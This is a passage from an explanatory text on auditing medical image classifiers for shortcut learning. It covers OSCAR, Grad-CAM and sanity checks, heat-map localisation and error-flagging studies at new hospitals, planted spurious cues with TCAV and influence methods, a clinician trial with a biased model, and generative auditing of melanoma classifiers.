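| Middle of the lungs | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Heart | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Chest wall | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Shoulders | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The rankings of the audited network and the sex network have a correlation of −0.2, which is not evidence of a shortcut. But the audited network and the baseline both rely mostly on the lungs, as they should, and this masks the differences between them. A partial correlation measures how closely two rankings agree after allowing for a third. After allowing for the baseline, the correlation between the audited network and the sex network is 0.84, because the chest wall ranks fourth in the baseline, second in the audited network and first in the sex network.

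Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. The correlations changed with how strongly the shortcut was linked to the label in the training data, and they were stable across random seeds. They could also be used to tell a cue in one place from one spread over the image. When the researchers weakened the influence of the suspicious regions at test time, the gap between the worst group and the others narrowed. This result is better evidence than the correlations that a network relies on the shortcut, because two networks may use the same region for different reasons. The chest wall, for example, might contain signs of both a patient's sex and fluid.

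An auditor can use OSCAR without seeing the cue, but needs to suspect what the cue is linked to and have that labelled in the data. In the photoacoustic study, OSCAR could have been used to look for a machine shortcut only because the researchers knew which machine had produced each image.

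## Heat maps compared with radiologists and tested at new hospitals

Researchers use OSCAR to compare heat maps over a whole test set. Hospital software can instead show a heat map beside each diagnosis, so that a doctor can notice when the network has used the wrong part of the image. This safeguard works only if the map reflects what the network computed and maps of wrong diagnoses look different from maps of right ones.

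### How to compute a heat map

The simplest kind of heat map is a gradient map. It colours each pixel by how much the score for a diagnosis would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation calculates this slope for every pixel by starting from the score instead of the loss and continuing back to the image.

In a network that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, the slopes are the weights. For the ward network with weights (2, 2), the map shows 2 for opacity and 2 for the marker, so an auditor can see that both matter equally. But this map is the same for every patient, so some methods multiply each slope by its input. For a patient with an opaque lung and no marker, this gives +2 for opacity and −2 for the marker.

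Slopes in a deep network vary from image to image and describe only the effect of small changes. If the score has levelled off, a pixel's slope can be near zero even though erasing the whole region would change the diagnosis. Integrated gradients, a method related to the one DeGrave and colleagues used on their COVID-19 detector, addresses this by averaging the slopes over a series of images from a blank one to the patient's.

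Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced what became one of the most common methods in medicine. Grad-CAM uses the last layer of the network that still records positions. When a DenseNet-121 reads an image of 320 by 320 pixels, this layer consists of 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 numbers, and each grid records where the image contains some learned feature. The method has five steps:

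1. Calculate the slope of the diagnosis's score for every number in every grid.
2. Average the slopes within each grid to get that grid's weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together, cell by cell.
4. Set negative totals to zero, which leaves only evidence for the diagnosis.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In an invented example with two grids of four cells, the average slope is 2 in the first grid and −1 in the second.

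| Cell | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | 2 × grid 1 − grid 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The map highlights the bottom left. The totals in the fourth column add up to 4, and in a DenseNet-121 this sum is the score for the diagnosis, apart from a constant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that such a map is not independent evidence about the diagnosis, because it only shows how the score is distributed over the image. A bright map therefore gives a doctor little evidence beyond the high score itself.

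Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made the same prediction. In that experiment they used Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. This second map resembles a gradient map but discards negative slopes on the way back to the image.

### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

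Two years later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of a photograph classifier with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back. A map that reflects the network's learning should change as the weights do. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same pictures throughout.

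The positive and negative values in the integrated gradients map stopped matching those of the original map almost as soon as the network's last layers were randomized. The outline of a bird in the photograph was still visible several stages of randomization later, so someone who only looked at the map might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

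The failing maps look plausible because they mostly trace the edges in the image. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Multiplying slopes by pixel values has a similar effect, because black pixels stay at zero whatever their slopes.

A method that fails these tests can't show what a network has learned. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead a doctor. Chapagai and colleagues ran the first test on the two networks in their study. After they randomised the last layer, the new Grad-CAM maps had a correlation with the originals of 0.03 for one network and −0.13 for the other, so Grad-CAM passed on both.

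### Pointing at the disease

Researchers can also evaluate heat maps by comparing them with radiologists' markings. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study of seven heat-map methods by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues. Two radiologists outlined the findings on chest X-rays from Stanford as a reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. For a heat map, the brightest pixel was used as the point. A point counted as a hit if it fell inside the reference outline.

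Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all of them did worse than the radiologists. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The networks recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of about 0.97, yet the heat map's brightest pixel was on the device only just over a third of the time.

Chapagai and colleagues used the Stanford outlines to test two networks that they had trained on NIH X-rays. One was a DenseNet-121. The other, ViT-B/16, was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and lets each square exchange information with all the others. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the hit rates were:

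| | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.888 |
| DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM | 0.575 |
| ViT-B/16 with Grad-CAM | 0.381 |

The rate varied greatly between findings. For DenseNet-121, it was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the NIH and 0.053 for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi.

### How much of the score comes from position

The heart is in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a heat map can score well on enlarged hearts by highlighting that place regardless of the image. To measure this effect, Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the highlighted area of each map and made three copies of the same size, one shifted, one placed at random and one at the centre of the image. For each finding, the heat map had to score higher than the best of the three copies.

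A box counted as correct if at least a tenth of it lay inside the radiologist's box. On NIH X-rays, Grad-CAM boxes from a DenseNet-121 had an average hit rate of 0.547 over eight findings, compared with 0.406 for the moved boxes. On Stanford X-rays, the moved boxes did slightly better than the originals, at 0.606 against 0.598. With class activation mapping, Grad-CAM's predecessor, a moved box was correct for every enlarged heart in the NIH X-rays, so DenseNet-121's hit rate of 0.964 on hearts is less impressive than it looks.

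Qiu also applied the test to the three radiologists from the Stanford study, to check that people could pass it. The radiologists' boxes did better than moved copies of the same boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison. The two standard kinds of heat map passed on two to four. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because it includes only findings that both groups of radiologists had marked.

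Position also affects comparisons with where radiologists look. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists as they read 91 chest X-rays. A plain outline of the lung region had a correlation of 0.637 with the radiologists' average gaze, about the same as another radiologist's gaze (0.632). The best Grad-CAM maps reached only 0.437.

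The researchers then subtracted from each map's score its similarity to the average gaze over all the X-rays. The lung outline's score dropped to −0.187, while the best Grad-CAM maps scored 0.029 and another radiologist scored 0.028. By this measure, Grad-CAM was as close to the radiologists as they were to one another, but both scores were barely above zero. On a second measure, the radiologists matched one another more closely than the maps matched them.

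### Right place, wrong reason

A heat map shows which parts of an image a network relied on, but not what it detected there. For example, a pneumonia network could recognise the hospital from the brightness and texture of the lungs and base its prediction on that. Its heat map could still be centred on the lungs, giving a radiologist no reason to object.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks with masks marking the image regions that experts considered important. This improved performance on data that differed from the training data, but the improvement didn't correspond closely to how far the heat maps had moved towards the experts' regions. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor performance on new data may not always lie in a particular part of the image.

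Qiu's own method shows that a heat map can agree more with radiologists while describing the network less accurately. It multiplies the network's class activation map by a second map, which comes from a model trained without diagnostic labels and marks places where the X-ray looks unusual compared with 1,000 others. On the NIH images, the combined map overlapped with radiologists' boxes more than Grad-CAM did, and a doctor would probably find it more convincing than either standard method. But when Qiu covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's score changed, the combined map matched those changes worse than both standard methods did.

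A heat map that misses the disease doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut. Saporta and colleagues point out that the network, the heat-map method or both can cause a poor match, and the match alone doesn't show which. For example, a Grad-CAM grid of 10 by 10 cells is too coarse to outline a small nodule. The network may also use real evidence outside the radiologist's outline, such as the absence of normal lung texture near the ribs when a lung has collapsed.

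At the NIH, the transformer ViT-B/16 had almost as high an AUC as DenseNet-121 (0.837 against 0.847), but its Grad-CAM maps were much less accurate. Chapagai and colleagues also made maps with LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple formula to the changes in the score, and with SHAP, which here averaged the slope of the score between reference X-rays and the patient's. For ViT-B/16, these two methods agreed moderately with each other on how strongly the evidence was concentrated in the chest, but hardly at all with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM, rather than the model, may therefore have caused many of the misses.

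### Can a map warn of a wrong diagnosis?

A heat map that doesn't identify the reason for a diagnosis could still be useful if maps of wrong diagnoses looked different from maps of correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this at the NIH and at hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. Each network decided whether each of up to 12 findings was present in an X-ray, making 303,768 decisions in total. The researchers call a positive decision a flag.

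| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi, two hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Source of labels | Software that read the reports | Consensus of three or five radiologists | Consensus of five radiologists |
| Decisions per network | 262,008 | 5,760 | 36,000 |
| Correct flags, DenseNet-121 | 35.8% | 52.9% | 43.4% |
| Correct flags, ViT-B/16 | 34.3% | 51.4% | 37.0% |

The networks still ranked patients well at the new hospitals, but the thresholds set at the NIH often didn't suit those hospitals. DenseNet-121 caught 42.4% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUC there was 0.83. For some other findings, the share caught rose. The mix of errors therefore differed between hospitals, and a warning about individual cases would be most valuable in that situation.

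The researchers scored each map by dividing the share of the highlighting that fell within the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of an image and contains 93% of the highlighting, the score is 1.55. A map that highlights everything equally scores 1. For DenseNet-121, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for correct and wrong flags alike. Fewer than 3% of the flags had maps that scored below 1, so the highlighting was seldom concentrated outside the chest, even when the flag was wrong.

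The next table gives each score's AUC for separating correct flags from wrong ones. Confidence is the distance between the network's output and the threshold for a flag.

| | Map score, DenseNet-121 | Map score, ViT-B/16 | Confidence, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.524 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.536 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.522 | 0.685 |

Map scores were close to chance except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, and even there confidence did better. LIME and SHAP maps gave similar results.

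The researchers also tested whether the map score, a weak signal alone, could improve a stronger error detector. They used NIH patients to calibrate a detector based on the network's confidence and on how much its output changed when they mirrored the image. For flags, adding the map score changed the detector's AUC by between −0.023 and +0.005, depending on the network and hospital, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011.

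The largest loss was for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. At the NIH, after adjusting for the other signals, flags were wrong slightly more often when more of the highlighting was inside the chest, so the detector learned to treat a plausible map as evidence of a wrong flag. In Hanoi, flags with plausible maps were more likely to be correct. Refitting the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi made it count a plausible map in a flag's favour, but didn't clearly improve the detection of wrong flags.

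Much of this reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Suppose a network is usually right about enlarged hearts and usually wrong about pneumonia, and its heat maps for hearts are more concentrated. Map scores would then separate right flags from wrong ones overall, even if they couldn't do so within either finding. At a hospital where the network is often wrong about hearts, the more concentrated maps would tend to accompany wrong flags instead. When Chapagai and colleagues compared flags for the same finding, DenseNet-121's median AUC was close to chance, at 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. The NIH labels may also have contributed, because the labelling software probably missed some real findings, so correct flags were counted as wrong.

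Maps were more informative about findings that the network had failed to flag. A missed finding tended to have more concentrated evidence than a correct negative, but the network's confidence mostly captured this difference already, because missed findings scored just below the threshold. After the researchers refitted the detector at each new hospital, the map score raised its AUC for missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and hospital.

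The model's confidence was a modest guide to which flags were correct, but it was more dependable than the map score. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. The error rate was 42.1% among the half with the highest confidence and 50.3% among the half with the highest map scores. At the NIH, choosing flags by map score was slightly worse than keeping them all.

The study is strong evidence against using one property of a heat map as an alarm. Its score treats the whole chest as a single region, so it counts a map that highlights the wrong lung as plausible. A radiologist might notice that error, but the researchers didn't show the maps to radiologists. They cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations failed to offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

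### Explanation or validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient's diagnosis. They recommend rigorous testing within and outside the original hospital instead, and oppose requiring explanations for clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) also cautions against such a requirement. Many of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by then were black boxes, and for these the requirement would mean relying on explanations constructed after the fact.

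DeGrave and colleagues, by contrast, call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. One argument for their view is that external tests miss shortcuts that work at every hospital.

The two sides have different uses of heat maps in mind. Ghassemi and colleagues are mainly concerned with a doctor who sees one map for one patient, and the results from Stanford and Hanoi support them. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps before deployment to find suspicious features, which they then tested by editing X-rays. The 2026 results don't count against that use. But a hospital that has labelled some of its own cases should probably use those cases first to reset the thresholds, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend, since the old thresholds missed nearly every case of oedema at Stanford.

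Regulators have not settled on a particular method of explanation, and neither the EU's AI Act nor the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 requires heat maps. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and makers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. In its draft, the FDA asked makers of AI-enabled devices for test results, including results for relevant groups of patients, and for clear information about a model's inputs, outputs and limitations.

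## Planted shortcuts: do explanations reveal a fault nobody has named?

DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to find suspicious features in their COVID-19 detector, but they couldn't tell how many others the maps didn't show. Researchers can measure how often explanations fail to reveal a shortcut if they plant one themselves, because they then know what the network relies on.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the images, and nobody has told her to look for tags. Earlier evidence was mixed on whether explanations would help her. A heat-map method had exposed a network that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but in several studies people had struggled to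 find such faults with explanations.

### Building a network with a known fault

The researchers trained networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They added a cue to the training images of one class only. The cue was a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, only images in the pre-puberty class had the tag.

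A network may not rely on a cue that is in its training data, so the team measured reliance with a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the network assigned to a class other than the cue's, added the cue, and calculated the share that the network then assigned to the cue's class. If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of older teenagers makes the network classify 90 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. The team called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

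### What the heat maps showed

The team tested four kinds of heat map: gradient maps, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of an image. They compared maps using a standard score for how alike two pictures look, which is 1 for identical pictures. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. With this score they made three comparisons:

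- Detection of a known cue: the faulty network's map of an image with the cue, compared with a picture that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
- Difference on clean images: the faulty network's map of an image without the cue, compared with a normal network's map of the same image. A high score means that an auditor who sees only clean images gets no warning.
- False alarms: the two networks' maps of an image with the cue. A high score means that a map can make a normal network look faulty.

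The average scores for hand X-rays were:

| Cue and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarms | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, clean images | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
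| Blur, false alarms | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. The exact figures for the blur are uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison.

Guided backpropagation was best at detecting the tag, although it had failed Adebayo's earlier randomisation tests. The method tends to trace edges, and a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it. The other methods had a similar problem. In the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the tag-only picture slightly better than those of faulty networks (0.76 against 0.71). A bright tag on a heat map therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on the tag.

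Adebayo and colleagues concluded that maps of clean images gave no reliable warning. Their numbers are hard to interpret. For three of the four methods, the faulty and normal networks' maps were only weakly similar, but the maps of two normal networks may also differ if the networks started from different random weights. The engineer in the example has no normal copy of her network for comparison, and an unusual map of a clean knee wouldn't lead her to think of a tag.

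### Testing a concept that someone has named

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how strongly a network's answer responds to a property that the auditor has chosen. The auditor collects images that have the property, such as a hospital tag, and others that don't, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the network's activations. The classifier's weights define a direction in which images become more "tag-like". For each image in a class, the auditor calculates the slope of the network's score for that class in this direction. The usual TCAV score is the share of these images for which the slope is positive.

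In the ward example, the last layer multiplies opacity by *a* and the marker by *b*. The marker's direction is (0, 1), so the slope is *b*, which is 0 for the network with weights (4, 0) and 4 for the one with weights (0, 4). Unlike a probe, TCAV therefore shows which network relies on the marker.

This works only if the marker and the disease vary independently in the auditor's example images. If the images all come from the original hospital, every film with a marker also shows an opaque lung. The linear classifier may then weight both numbers equally, which gives the direction (1, 1). The slope is then *a* + *b*, which is 4 for all three networks in the example, so TCAV can't distinguish them.

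For the hand X-rays, the team used TCAV to test for the planted cues and for six regions that radiologists inspect, including the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV distinguished faulty networks from normal ones when they tested for the tag or the stripes, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the hand regions, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. An auditor who listed every medically sensible concept would therefore have found nothing wrong. TCAV did produce fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

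A method called ACE is meant to work without a list by cutting images into segments and treating these as candidate concepts. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### Ranking the training images

Another kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on one prediction. A training image's influence is how much the loss on a test image would change if the engineers retrained the network with that training image counting slightly more. Retraining for each of 12,282 hand X-rays would take too long, so a formula estimates the change from the slopes of the loss for the two images and the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the team applied the formula to simpler models that they had trained to imitate the networks.

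When a test image had the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the network was faulty than if it was not. An auditor could notice this, but only after choosing a test image with the cue and recognising what the top-ranked images had in common.

One common check on such rankings could mislead an auditor. It measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image, on the assumption that a network that has learned the right features will draw on similar cases. This share was higher for faulty networks, because every tagged training image belonged to one class.

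### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the classifier might rely on spurious cues and gave the other group no warning. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the classifier's predictions. The median ratings were:

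| Explanation | No warning, normal network | No warning, faulty network | Warning, normal network | Warning, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty network only when they had both a warning and TCAV scores. Without a warning, explanations still lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3. But a 3 is neutral, and people who saw influential training images also gave the normal network a 3.

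The paper reports these ratings but not how many participants noticed the cue. Some may have lowered their rating because the explanation confused them. The study is also weak evidence about doctors, who know what a diagnosis should depend on and might notice a strange heat map without a warning.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

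Participants assessed two patients without AI and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted age, although clinicians were told it predicted pneumonia. It gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these maps were obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was wrong.

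Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points:

| Model and explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no heat map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard, heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased, no heat map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased, heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps could therefore have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, or lowered accuracy slightly further. But even with the maps, clinicians were clearly less accurate than they had been without AI. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have.

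The participants were answering a web survey rather than treating patients, and they were fairly young, with a median age of 34. Radiologists might have read the maps better. Each person also saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice that the model kept predicting pneumonia in very old patients. Still, many clinicians followed the prediction even though the maps showed the fault plainly, which removed the hardest part of the engineer's problem.

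### Are planted cues too artificial?

In some ways, real shortcuts are probably harder to find than the cues in these experiments. Adebayo and colleagues planted one cue at a time in every training image of a class, and kept only networks whose predictions the cue could nearly always override. In hospital data, a network may combine several weak cues with real signs of disease. If explanations miss a strong, isolated blur, they are unlikely to do better with a faint difference in contrast between two scanners.

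In another way, the experiment was too hard, because the comparison on clean images assumes that the auditor never looks at an image with the cue. A real shortcut is usually present in the images an auditor already has. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, noticed the side markers in heat maps of ordinary X-rays. Outside medicine, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) mentions a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The negative result is therefore weaker for visible tags than for blur, which an auditor can overlook even in an image that has it.

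Researchers can also plant cues that occur naturally. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes sound classifiers trained on recordings that paired a target with a background sound, such as applause with laughter or birds with wind. Removing the background sound significantly reduced performance for four of the five pairs. The fifth, dogs with clocks, showed no significant change, which confirms that a network can ignore a cue in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, therefore first searches the data for possible shortcuts, then tests which ones the model relies on.

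### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) challenged the negative result by replacing the human auditor with a classifier. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 140 of the 200 networks and tested whether it could tell which explanations from the other 60 came from faulty networks.

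With integrated gradients maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was almost as accurate for clean images from classes unrelated to the cue, whose maps contain no sign of a fault that a person would recognise. Concept-based explanations were less informative, with an accuracy of 57% to 74%.

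The team also criticised the earlier similarity scores. In their test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, almost as high as perfect maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity near zero between two images of random noise, so the result may depend heavily on how researchers calculate the score.

These experiments show that a heat map can contain evidence of a fault that people miss. But the classifier had learned from many networks already labelled as faulty or normal, and the cue was the same throughout. The engineer with one arthritis network has no such collection, and can't make one without knowing which cue to plant.

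### Searching for several shortcuts at once

A more recent method, described in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to solve this problem. It extends OSCAR, which compares heat maps from the audited network, a baseline and a network that predicts a suspected attribute. Because OSCAR combines the maps from a whole dataset, it can miss a shortcut that appears in only some images. The new method makes two maps for each image. One marks where the audited network agrees with the attribute network after allowing for the baseline, and the other marks where it agrees with the baseline after allowing for the attribute network. The method then groups images with similar pairs of maps.

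In one test, the team trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on data in which 90% of the patients with fluid were women and 90% of those without it were men. The shortcut maps tended to highlight the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, while the maps of real evidence highlighted the lungs. The groups also helped locate errors. In all five datasets, which included faces, birds, tumour tissue and moles, the 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the errors.

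To check whether the networks relied on the marked regions, the researchers weakened each network's internal signals from the shortcut regions and strengthened those from regions with real evidence. This reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups of patients from 36.9 to about 24 percentage points for a vision transformer that detected fluid, but the gap stayed at about 41 points for a ResNet, a convolutional network. In the tumour and mole images, weakening the shortcut signals alone didn't reliably help, probably because differences in staining, colour or resolution affect the whole image.

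The method doesn't overcome the negative result from 2022. The groups it discovers are different visual patterns linked to one attribute, and the auditor still has to name that attribute and have labels for it, as with OSCAR. Achara and colleagues suggest using other methods to propose attributes and then testing these one at a time. But if the engineer never thinks of comparing hospitals, she has no reason to train the attribute network that would lead her to the tag.

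### Using the network's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to searching for unknown cues. Its method needs test images labelled with the correct answers, but no labels for possible shortcuts. It breaks the network's activations down into about ten recurring patterns and shows the auditor image patches that represent each one. For every image the network got wrong, the method then calculates a change to the activations that would make the right answer more likely.

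Suppose a network tends to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them. When it misses a waterbird on land, the bird's own features are already in the picture, so the correction tends to add the pattern for water. When it mistakes a landbird on a lake for a waterbird, the correction tends to remove that pattern. The method flags patterns that corrections consistently add in missed cases and remove in false alarms.

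The team tested this on bird photographs, where the background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. The flagged patterns mostly showed backgrounds. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random patterns resulted in 43.7%.

The method was worse at identifying a cue that isn't confined to one place. In photographs of faces, the researchers had linked hair colour to gender. The flagged patterns correlated only weakly with gender and seemed to capture the length and shape of the hair, but suppressing these patterns still raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%.

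Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when there are enough mistakes to analyse. In the ward example, the network that relies only on the metal marker makes no mistakes on patients from its own hospital, so an auditor would first have to find patients who break the pattern, such as someone with pneumonia on a different ward.

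## Five skin-cancer classifiers examined with altered images

Vitry and colleagues searched for unknown cues by analysing a network's mistakes. An auditor can also take any image, alter it until the network changes its answer, and ask an expert what is different. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this with five classifiers for melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. They reported the work in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Three of the researchers had earlier audited the COVID-19 detector that relied on side markers.

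They first tried three kinds of heat map, but learned little from them except that a classifier probably relied on the mole. A mole's colour, texture and pattern all occupy the same patch of skin, so highlighting the mole doesn't show which of them the classifier uses.

### The classifiers and their test scores

| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known 2017 classifier, trained on the same data | Dermoscopic and clinical |
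| ModelDerm 2018 | University research; a later version has European approval | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Phone app | Unpublished |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition | Dermoscopic |

Doctors take dermoscopic images through a magnifying instrument that reveals deeper layers of the skin. Clinical images are ordinary photographs.

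The researchers gave all five classifiers the same task, which was to tell melanomas from harmless growths that resemble them, such as ordinary moles. They used three collections of images:

- ISIC 2019, with 20,260 dermoscopic images, mostly of light skin
- Fitzpatrick17k, with 889 clinical images from online dermatology atlases
- DDI, with 282 clinical images from Stanford's clinics, showing a wide range of skin tones

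Of the three image collections, only DDI is known not to overlap with any classifier's training data, because it became public after the researchers had obtained the classifiers. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on it. DDI is probably harder than the other two collections, because it includes rare conditions and consists of growths that doctors had thought worth a biopsy, so these results don't prove that the classifiers relied on shortcuts.

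The classifiers also had different strengths. SIIM-ISIC did best on the clinical images in Fitzpatrick17k, although it was trained only on dermoscopic ones. The researchers took such differences as a sign that the five relied on different features.

### Training a generator against a fixed classifier

The researchers had used CycleGAN on COVID-19 X-rays, but it learns how two datasets differ without access to the classifier. For the skin classifiers, they adapted Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, a method that trains an image generator using the classifier being audited. They trained ten generators, two for each classifier, with one on ISIC and one on Fitzpatrick17k.

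A generator receives a photograph and a target score between 0 and 1, and produces an altered photograph. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the generator's weights change. The generator's loss is the sum of three penalties:

- The first is higher the further the classifier's score for the altered image is from the target.
- The second is higher if another network, the discriminator, can tell the altered image from real photographs.
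- The third is higher if the generator can't turn the altered image back into the original, or if it changes the original when the target is the score the original already has.

As in CycleGAN, the third penalty keeps the altered image similar to the original. The published method used a weight of 100 for this penalty, which made the changes too small to see, so the team lowered it to 3.

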